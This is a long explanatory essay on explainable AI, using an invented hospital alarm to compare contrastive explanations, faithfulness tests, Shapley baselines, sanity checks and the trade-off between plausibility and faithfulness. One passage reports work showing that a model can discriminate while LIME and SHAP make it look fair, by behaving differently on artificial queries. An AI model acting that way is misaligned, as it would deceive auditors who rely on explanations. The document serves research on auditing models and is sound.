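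The designer can calculate the causes of the alarm, but a preference for simple explanations could lead to some being left out, for example by reporting "lactate is high" without mentioning the ward. The nurse still has to judge whether one illness or two explains the patient's readings, and many systems that diagnose patients or machines have to make the same kind of choice. When such a system finds that two faults together are more likely than one, it should show their combined probability. If it only shows how often each fault occurs, the operator has to work out the combined probability. Most of Lombrozo's participants could do that calculation, but many did not use it.

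### Cite causes, not bare statistics

Someone draws a ball from a bag that contains only red balls. The fact that all the balls in the bag are red explains why the person drew a red ball and not a blue one, but it does not explain why that ball is red. A better answer to that question is that someone painted it. Miller takes this example from earlier work and adds one of his own. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Explaining why most of them did would help, and explaining what happened in her own paper would help more.

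A nurse responding to an alarm may want to know why it went off, and also needs to know how seriously to take it. The message "seven in ten patients with this score deteriorate" helps only with the second, because it describes a group and doesn't connect this patient's readings to the score. The screen can show both the cause and the percentage if it keeps them separate, presenting the cause as the reason for the alarm and the percentage as a guide to how often such alarms are correct.

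The ward's effect is harder to explain in causal terms. The designer can say that the model adds 2 points because, in its training data, patients with high lactate on ward B deteriorated more often. This is a cause of the model's behaviour, but the operator may then ask why those patients deteriorated more often. If nobody knows, the designer should say so in the explanation.

### Fit the answer to the listener

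*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) treats an explanation as one side of a conversation, so it has to follow Grice's (1975) conversational maxims as well as name a cause. The maxims require a speaker to avoid falsehoods and claims without enough evidence (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

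For the alarm, the maxim of quantity rules out giving the complete formula. The maxim of relation rules out citing lactate to a nurse who is thinking of a patient on ward A with an equally high reading. The maxim of manner rules out a label such as "LACT_HI × WARD_B", which a developer might copy from the code.

If designers ignore the maxim of quantity, irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of relevant ones. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, which Miller describes, participants predicted the grades of a student called David. Some learned that he studied 3 hours a week, others 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the first group more optimistic and the second less so, an effect Tetlock and Boettger called dilution. Participants seem to have assumed that nobody would mention a fact that did not matter. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned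 that the facts had been picked at random. A bar chart that includes the irrelevant point for age could weaken the effect of the lactate reading in the same way.

How much an explanation should include depends on what the listener knows. In another study from Miller's survey, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the listener did not already know.

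Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a formal version of this idea, which Miller summarises. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations that the listener considers possible, and an explanation as facts that rule some of those situations out until the cause is clear. Repeating the chart to a nurse who has just read it rules nothing out. What the nurse does not know is how the model combines the readings with the ward. Halpern and Pearl's theory allows for this, since an explanation can also describe the model itself. For the alarm, the screen could show:

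> Lactate is high. On ward B, this is enough to set off the alarm. On other wards, blood pressure would also have to be low.

This message is only slightly longer than "lactate is high", but the nurse learns from it what would have happened on another ward. It leaves out age, the points and the threshold without misrepresenting when the alarm goes off.

The operator may still ask why the ward matters, so the system should be able to answer follow-up questions. To do this, it needs at least a record of what it has already explained. EDGE, an early program by Alison Cawsey that explained complex subjects to learners, also kept a record of what the user knew. It updated this record by asking direct questions and by noticing when the user wanted something clarified. Miller notes that its evaluation was informal and involved only a few people. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed rules for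 ending such a dialogue, because a person can respond to every answer with another "why?". One rule lets the explainer stop for practical reasons, which an operator with a patient waiting will often have.

Sometimes it is best to explain only when the operator asks. People mostly want explanations for things that surprise them, and Miller's warning about unprompted explanations applies strongly to a ward where alarms sound all day. But explaining only on request works less well when the system is wrong in a way that looks normal. High lactate seems a sensible reason for an alarm, so a nurse would have no reason to ask about the ward. Designers should therefore point out such unexpected rules at least once, in training or the first time they affect a result, and can let operators look up familiar ones.

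### An experiment with contrastive explanations

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. The systems were BDI agents, programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so they can report the reasons for an action. His method starts from the full list of reasons and removes those that do not help explain why the agent did not choose the foil, the alternative the question asks about. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it did not borrow a colleague's card, only two parts remain: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

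Winikoff first measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans. When the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, however long the full one was.

He then recruited people online and received 161 responses. He analysed 104 of these, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

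| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Higher for both systems |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six |
| Participants' own sense of understanding | Higher in one scenario of six |
| Quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
| Whether the level of detail was right | No significant difference |
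| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |

The result for trust is the clearest. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. The result for understanding is weak, partly because six separate tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly a one in four chance of giving at least one positive result by luck. The understanding ratings also measure only whether people felt that they understood.

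Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. He also cites a study of a health-support program for children with diabetes, in which explanations made users less likely to follow the program's recommendations.

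The increase in trust was appropriate because the robot and the drone behaved sensibly in every scenario. But the experiment did not test whether contrastive explanations help people notice a system's mistakes. If the explanations raised trust just as much when the system was wrong, they would do harm.

The two scenarios in which people preferred full explanations show how a poor choice of foil can spoil a contrastive explanation. In the first, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula and gave its reason as "I have a spatula". This explains why it did not toss the pancake in the air, but not that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had that foil in mind. In the second, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it had not yet reached the station, which explains why it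 was not already charging, but not why it was not guiding the rescuer. The reason for that was its low battery, which only the full explanation included. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, which his participants could not do.

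## Checking that the explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. To a nurse, "blood pressure is falling" sounds medically right and "being on ward B contributed" sounds like a software fault, but only the second correctly explains the invented alarm.

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude comparisons with answers people prepared in advance, such as the words an annotator marked as relevant. Those answers record what a model should have used, and a model that makes a mistake may have used something else. The same objection applies to checking whether a heatmap covers the tumour in a scan. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, points out that better overlap shows that the heatmap is in the right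 place, but not that the model relies more on the tumour.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined researcher can always find a case where it departs from the model. Many papers had found such cases for various methods, but a hospital can't use those findings to decide whether a method is good enough for its alarm. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by type of input, so that people could rely on an explanation for some cases and not for others. They leave the measures for other researchers to develop.

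### Removing the named inputs, or keeping only those

Most tests of a feature attribution change the input and record how the output changes. Two common tests come from research on text. Let s(x) be the model's score for a case x, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation marks as important.

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop means that the model depended on the named inputs.
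- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A small drop means that the named inputs are enough to produce the score, so lower is better.

The nurse's patient scores 6. "Removing" one of this patient's inputs means resetting it to the value for a patient with no risk factors: normal lactate, another ward, or an age of 70 or under.

| Inputs named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
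|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ward | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Age | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Lactate and ward | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Lactate and age | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The two tests rank the pairs differently, with "lactate and age" doing better on comprehensiveness and "lactate and ward" doing better on sufficiency. The ward adds points only when lactate is high, so removing the ward makes no difference once lactate has been removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between either of them and a third test described below.

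For the nurse, "lactate and ward" is the better answer, because they alone reach 5 points and set off the alarm, while lactate and age reach only 4. The tests show this if they use the alarm as the output, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Removing either pair turns the alarm off, so both pairs get the best possible comprehensiveness score, 1. But only lactate and ward keep the alarm on by themselves, so only they get the best possible sufficiency score, 0.

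Naming all three inputs gets the best possible result on both tests, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. A similar problem arises with attribution methods that score every word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the tests can penalise a method merely because its scores cause more or less information to be removed, and proposes a correction.

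### Shapley values, for the score and for the alarm

The drops from removing lactate, ward and age one at a time add up to 8 points, although the whole score is only 6, because the 2 points that depend on both lactate and ward are counted twice. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume each input contributes independently, which is not true here.

Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based, avoid the double counting. In game theory, they divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation, the players are the model's n inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

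φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average amount that i adds over all orders.

Normal blood pressure never adds anything to this patient's score, which leaves three inputs and six orders. Lactate adds 3 points in the three orders where it comes before the ward and 5 in the three where it comes after, an average of 4. The ward adds nothing before lactate and 2 points after it, an average of 1. Age always adds 1. The three averages now add up to 6, as they should.

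The ward and age therefore get equal values, although removing the ward cancels the alarm and removing age does not. These values explain the score. Explaining the alarm requires setting v(S) to 1 when the alarm is on and 0 when it is off. The alarm is on exactly when lactate and the ward are both present, so each gets 1/2 and age gets 0.

Shanklin and colleagues show that splitting a joint effect between factors can hide the most important ones. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter that gives two reasons lists late payments and credit checks. Yet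 correcting either of the first two factors would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Removing one input at a time is not always better. Shanklin and colleagues give the opposite case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is present. When both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. The same happens in the hospital alarm when a patient with high lactate is in ward B and has low blood pressure.

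### The choice of baseline

All these calculations need a baseline, the value that replaces a missing input. The table gives Shapley values for the same patient's score with three baselines.

| Compared with | Lactate | Ward | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with no risk factors | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The average over all 16 combinations of inputs | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same patient on ward A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

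All three rows are correct. Normal blood pressure gets −1 in the second row because half of the combinations include low blood pressure, which would have added 2 points. The third row is the answer for a nurse who wonders why a similar patient on ward A did not set off an alarm, so choosing a baseline means choosing a foil. Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one.

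For credit decisions, Shanklin and colleagues recommend comparing a rejected applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused rather than approved. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed a method that allows this comparison, but illustrated it with a much stronger applicant. By the same reasoning, an explanation of the hospital alarm should compare the patient who set it off with one who almost did.

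*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes a more serious criticism of using averages as a baseline, as SHAP does. In one example, a model has two yes/no inputs. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while the second gets 1/4. The average output over all four combinations is 3/4, and fixing the first input at 1 raises it to 1. But if the second input is already fixed at 1, the average is 5/4, and fixing the first lowers it to 1. The first input's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, +1/4 and −1/4, which cancel out.

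*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of inputs. The hospital alarm has a mild version of this problem. With the average baseline, normal blood pressure gets a Shapley value of −1/12, although no blood pressure reading could have stopped this alarm.

Létoffé and colleagues correct this by setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output whatever the others are, and to 0 otherwise. For the alarm, this gives lactate and the ward 1/2 each and the rest 0. They report essentially no correlation between the corrected rankings and SHAP's on 11 datasets, which fairly describes most of the datasets, but not all. On a scale where 1 means that the top features match perfectly, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84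 for a small table of flower measurements. For complex models, nobody can check every possible input, so the guarantee covers only a sample.

### How often a surrogate agrees with the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so researchers can compare these directly with the model's. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, give the general formula as an average loss over N cases:

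(1/N) Σ L(f(x), g(x)),

where f is the model, g is the surrogate and L measures how far apart their outputs are. If L is 0 when they agree and 1 when they disagree, then one minus the average is the share of cases in which they agree.

The alarm has four yes/no inputs, which gives 16 possible combinations. In the eight with normal lactate, neither the model nor any of the three rules below sounds the alarm. The table covers the other eight. Each row stands for two combinations, one with a patient over 70 and one with a younger patient.

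| Patient with high lactate | Model | "Lactate high" | "Lactate high and blood pressure low" | "Lactate high and (blood pressure low or ward B)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward B, low blood pressure | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Ward B, normal blood pressure | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Other ward, low blood pressure | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Other ward, normal blood pressure | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
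| Agreement over all 16 | | 14 | 14 | 16 |

The first two rules have the same overall agreement with the model, but the second wrongly predicts no alarm for the nurse's patient, who is on ward B with normal blood pressure. It therefore can't explain that patient's alarm, because a surrogate used to explain one decision must at least reproduce that decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's grading by type of input would reveal that the first rule always matches the model on ward B, while the second always matches it everywhere else.

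High agreement can also be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A rule that never sounds the alarm agrees with the model in 10 of the 16 combinations. If 95% of the hospital's patients have normal lactate, this rule agrees with the model for at least 95% of patients. Researchers should therefore report how often such a trivial rule agrees with the model, and count false alarms and missed alarms separately.

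The third rule is equivalent to the message suggested for the nurse's screen, so that message is a perfect surrogate for the alarm. It is not a surrogate for the score, since it treats 5 points and 8 points alike. The message also does not add up points as the model does, so even complete agreement shows only that the two behave alike, not that they work in the same way. Larger models have too many input combinations to test them all. With 30 yes/no inputs there are more than a billion, so researchers have to test a sample, which may miss a rare but important exception.

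### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing an input can produce a case that could not exist. If ward B admitted only people over 70, resetting this patient's age could create a patient the hospital would never have. The points table would still give a sensible score, but a trained network's output might be unpredictable, because the network was never trained on such a case. A large change in the output might then mean that the input was important, or only that the altered case was unlike the training data.

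The problem is worst for images, where there is no obvious way to remove a pixel. In the deletion test, researchers replace pixels in order of their supposed importance and record how fast the model's output falls. In the insertion test, they start with a blank or blurred image, restore the pixels in the same order and record how fast the output rises. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs. Changing the replacement, for example from grey to noise or shuffled pixels, changed the ranking of the methods.

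They prove that this happens even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the weight times the pixel's value, so attribution methods that rank pixels by that product do best. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the pixel's value, so methods that rank pixels by weight do best. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and another a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. The second pixel matters more when pixels are set to zero (0.9 against 0.2), and the first matters more when noise is added (2 against 1).

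The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but that was because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike those in the network's training data. Picard and colleagues tried several existing replacements, but none removed the information well while keeping the image realistic. They then built a new one, an image designed to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It reduced the trade-off between these two aims but did not eliminate it.

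These experiments show that the tests are unstable, but not how inaccurate they are, because nobody knows which pixels a trained network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. They therefore knew which pixels mattered. Designing only the data would not have been enough. When they trained another network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, it reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre.

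They then made two versions of the hand-built network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. For each version, they ranked attribution methods with three removal-based tests and compared these rankings with the true one. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
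|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, which compares the summed scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the reactions were unpredictable, the insertion test was no better than guessing. The choice of baseline also affected the attribution methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel on the way from a baseline image to the real one. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was pure black. A network that counts coloured pixels is much simpler than one that reads scans, so these figures may not carry over to medical images. Even so, if a test fails when the right answer is known, there is little reason to trust it on networks where the answer is unknown.

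People can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe work showing that a model can discriminate against real applicants while LIME and SHAP explanations make it look fair. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, and the model can behave differently on those than on real ones.

One remedy is to retrain the model so that the altered cases are no longer unfamiliar. Researchers remove the supposedly most important features from all the data, train a new model, and check whether it loses more accuracy than one trained after random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation and examines a new model rather than the one the operator is using. Another remedy is to replace the removed values with realistic ones from a generative model, but that model then needs checking too.

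### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a more basic kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are heatmaps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when what it learned is removed. As Subhash and colleagues describe, Adebayo's team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers all at once, one layer at a time, or progressively from the last layer to the first. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it had nothing real to learn about the classes.

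The best-known failures were guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that trace a network's output back to the pixels using modified rules. Their maps stayed much the same after the network's weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some methods were acting as edge detectors, drawing a picture's outlines regardless of what the network did with it. Such maps look convincing because people also recognise objects by their outlines. Simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the test.

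The results were less clear for other methods, partly because it is hard to decide how much change is enough. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing the shuffled-label test, while Subhash and colleagues report that its maps were visually ambiguous. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier by randomizing its weights. One type of map still had a similarity of 0.963 to the original on a common measure, where 1 means identical. Yet the ranking of the image regions had partly reversed, and the top tenth of regions overlapped with the original top tenth hardly more than by chance.

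Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other tests because of its known shortcomings, and reports that explanations from one of its own methods barely changed when the last three layers were randomized. Failing the check is a strong reason not to use a method to explain what a model has learned. A method that passes has been cleared of only one gross fault, since its map can change completely when the weights do and still be wrong about the trained network.

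### What recent work recommends

Measures of faithfulness also disagree on explanations other than heatmaps. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of whether a language model's written explanations were faithful gave opposite results in an average of 48% of cases on one set of questions. Some researchers have concluded from similar results that certain measures are too unreliable for real use.

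Shanklin and colleagues reply that many of the measures disagree because they test different claims. "Lactate and ward" might mean that the alarm depended on these inputs, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to cause it, which sufficiency tests. Importance scores of 4, 1 and 1 might also be predictions of how far the score would fall. The third test in their proof, infidelity, measures how wrong such predictions are:

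infidelity = average of [ predicted change − actual change ]²

The average depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one input at a time, the scores 5, 2 and 1 have no error, and the Shapley values are wrong by 1 for both lactate and the ward. If the tester removes all three inputs together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 6, while the other scores predict a fall of 8.

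They advise deciding what the explanation claims, choosing the measure that tests this claim, and justifying the choice by the purpose of the explanation and any rules that apply to it. This accounts well for the disagreements on the invented alarm, but not for the failure of the insertion test in *AttributionLab*, where the test ranked the methods badly against a known right answer. A measure therefore has to work on the model in question as well as fit the claim.

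Akter recommends treating removal-based scores as complementary rather than definitive evidence. Sarpong and Commey turn similar advice into a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions. The checklist includes the exact output explained, the baseline, how the method represents missing inputs, the result of at least one randomisation check, and known weaknesses that apply to the case. They also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, meaning how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability measures need careful interpretation, because a faithful explanation should change abruptly wherever the model does, as happens with the alarm between wards A and B.

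These scores don't measure whether an explanation is useful to people, but developers can use them to catch a false one before it reaches an operator. The record for the nurse's message could be short, stating that the message explains the alarm and not the score, compares the patient with similar patients on other wards, and agrees with the model in all 16 combinations. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the entry on agreement would have to state which cases the developers tested, how they chose them and where the explanation failed.

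## Why a comprehensible explanation may not be faithful

The message for the nurse's screen is easy to follow and matches the alarm in every case. Many explanations have only one of these properties, because comprehensibility depends on the reader and faithfulness depends on the model. The table shows all four combinations for the nurse's patient, a 75-year-old on ward B with high lactate and normal blood pressure.

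| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | "Lactate is high. On ward B, this is enough to set off the alarm. On other wards, blood pressure would also have to be low." | "Blood pressure is falling." |
| Not comprehensible during an alarm | The full formula, with its points and threshold | "LACT_HI × BP_LO: +0.83" |

The nurse can see from the message that the ward made the difference, and goes to the bedside knowing that this alarm depends on an unusual rule.

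"Blood pressure is falling" is the most dangerous of the four because it gives the nurse no reason to doubt it. A nurse who believes it may prepare for the wrong problem, while one who checks will find a normal reading and may dismiss the alarm as a fault, even though the high lactate is real. The nurse can at least check within a minute, but a loan officer who reads that a model refused an applicant because of "unstable income" may be unable to find out whether that was the reason.

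A nurse in a hurry will probably skip the formula and rely on clinical judgement. In that case the formula does no direct harm, and it remains useful to anyone who investigates the alarm later. The nurse would also skip "LACT_HI × BP_LO", an invented example of developer's shorthand. It means that high lactate combined with low blood pressure set off the alarm. This patient does not have that combination, so an investigator who decoded the shorthand would look for the fault in the wrong place.

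### How unfaithful explanations win

Comprehensible but unfaithful explanations can spread without anyone intending to deceive. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive methods of producing explanations. A descriptive method finds the most faithful explanation that a chosen format allows, such as a decision tree of limited depth. A persuasive method gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or capacity, which includes shortening an explanation in good faith.

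Herman is concerned that researchers who choose between explanation methods by testing them on people can end up favoring less faithful ones. Users trust and understand a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a method can score better by giving less faithful explanations that agree with them. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that score best, unintentionally adding to the bias.

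Suppose a hospital asks its nurses to rate two tools that explain the alarm. One lists the ward as a factor, and the other lists blood pressure instead. Many nurses would prefer the second because only blood pressure makes medical sense, so the hospital would buy the less faithful tool.

Herman offers this as an argument and reports no experiment. The danger is greatest when the test measures satisfaction or trust. If the hospital instead asked the nurses to predict which patients would set off the alarm, the tool that mentioned blood pressure would do badly on ward B.

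In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it. Developers who reward a system for convincing explanations are optimizing it for a different goal from the user's. This matters most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation reveals an innocent mistake, whereas a merely convincing one hides it, which they compare to a lie.

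They illustrate this with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The model has a selector, which highlights a few words, and a predictor, which sees only those words and labels the review positive or negative. Its developers have trained the selector to imitate the highlights that people choose. In the training data, "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews, so the selector treats this review as negative. But people rarely give the name of a country as their reason, so the selector highlights "disappointed" and the predictor labels the review negative. To the user, the model seems to have given too much weight to that word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

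By the usual standard this highlight is faithful, since the predictor saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation also has to work the way its readers assume it does. To test whether real systems of this type might break that condition, they trained another network to guess a system's answer from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where chance accuracy would be 50%, the network reached 69% for one system and 54% for another. The highlights therefore carried information that no reader would look for, though this does not prove that the predictors used it.

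Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, come close to the opposite view. They argue that practitioners care less about how the algorithm decided than about why its recommendation makes sense. A clinician who sees a recommended change of dose with scores of 0.12 for age and 0.15 for kidney function still lacks a medical reason for it. Meske and colleagues propose using language models to supply that reason and, where appropriate, prioritising plausibility in context over exhaustive technical detail.

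Their evidence comes from work with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts. It can show what practitioners want, but not whether such explanations help them notice mistakes. Asking why a recommendation makes sense also assumes that it does. For the invented alarm, a fluent account of why high lactate is dangerous would answer that question without telling the nurse about the ward. Meske and colleagues accept that someone has to ensure that explanations stay faithful. One way would be to show the medical background separately from the reason for the alarm, so that the nurse does not mistake one for the other.

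### Putting a price on simplicity

LIME, the surrogate method that fits a simple model near one case, makes the choice between faithfulness and simplicity explicit. Its developers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, defined the best explanation of a case x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the model, L measures how badly g misfits f, πₓ gives more weight to cases that resemble x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. As Herman notes, complexity here stands in for how hard an explanation is to interpret.

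Suppose the developer scores each rule for the alarm by adding the share of the 16 equally weighted input combinations in which it disagrees with the model to a penalty of p for each condition in the rule. A lower score is better. "Lactate is high" is wrong in two combinations, so it scores 2/16 + p. The exact rule, "lactate is high and either blood pressure is low or the patient is on ward B", has three conditions and scores 3p. The simpler rule scores lower once p exceeds 1/16. Once p exceeds 1/4, the rule with the lowest score is one that never sounds the alarm, which has no conditions and scores 6/16. The developer sets p, since nothing about the patient or the model determines it, and the nurse never sees its value.

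Herman suggests adding the user's expectations to the sum, so that researchers can see and control their influence:

C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²,

where C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the nurse expects an alarm only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low. The table sets p at 0.1 and again uses shares of the 16 combinations instead of totals.

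| Rule | Disagrees with the model | Disagrees with the nurse | Cost if C = 0 | Cost if C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sound the alarm | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Lactate high | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | **0.225** | 0.350 |
| Lactate high and blood pressure low | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.325 | **0.325** |
| The exact rule | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.300 | 0.363 |

The explanation "lactate high" scores highest if the nurse's expectations get no weight. If they get half the weight, the rule the nurse already believed scores highest, even though it wrongly predicts no alarm for the nurse's own patient. Choosing explanation methods by user ratings could have the same effect without anyone explicitly setting a value for C.

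Covering fewer cases removes much of the conflict between comprehensibility and faithfulness. For example, a rule could cover only the nurse's patient and the four patients who differ in a single input. The alarm stays on if the patient is younger or has low blood pressure, and turns off if lactate is normal or the patient is on another ward. The rule "lactate is high and the patient is on ward B" matches all five cases with two conditions, so its penalty is 2p. The rule "lactate is high" is wrong in one case of five, so its penalty is 1/5 + p. The accurate rule therefore has the lower penalty when p is below 1/5. But it can be wrong for patients who differ in more than one input, such as one on ward A with high lactate and low blood pressure. A short local rule is therefore safe only if the operator knows which cases it covers.

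### Four ways to handle the conflict

Some researchers regard the conflict as unavoidable. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a list of all a classifier's internal numbers would be entirely faithful but useless, while a gross simplification would be easy to understand but might mislead. They expect the most useful explanations to lie in between. This describes large networks well, because they probably have no short, exact explanation, but it is not true of every model. The message on the nurse's screen is both short and exact because it describes only when the alarm goes off and ignores the score behind it. How severe the conflict is depends on the model and on what the operator needs to know.

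Rudin would avoid the conflict by using a model simple enough to read. The hospital could drop the ward from its model, and then the whole alarm would be "lactate is high and blood pressure is low". But that alarm would not sound for the nurse's patient. If the ward term only compensated for a faulty analyser, the hospital can repair the analyser and lose nothing by dropping the term. But if patients with high lactate really are sicker on ward B, the simpler model will miss some of them, so its explanations will be faithful but its decisions will be worse.

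Evidence from text models suggests that restricting a model to make it easier to explain can greatly reduce its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for three systems that highlight words first and then decide from those words alone. In 23 of 25 comparisons, these systems made 3% to 199% more errors than a similar network that read the full text. The networks also differed in other ways, and the parts that made the decisions were still black boxes, so this is only indirect evidence about the readable models that Rudin recommends.

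A designer can also leave things out of an explanation without including anything false. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure in which the model decides from the full text, a separate step selects some of the words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The designer presents the selected words only as support for the decision, not as everything that influenced it. Applied to the alarm, this check, a form of the sufficiency test, rejects "lactate is high" and accepts "lactate is high and the patient is on ward B".

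However, even a true and sufficient explanation can mislead. Suppose the patient also has low blood pressure. The explanation "lactate is high and blood pressure is low" passes the check, but a nurse could conclude that treating the blood pressure would stop the alarm. It would not, because the patient would still score 6 on ward B. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) address this kind of error, where users infer something false that the explanation never stated, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They propose pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves open. Here the second could be "normal blood pressure alone would not stop this alarm".

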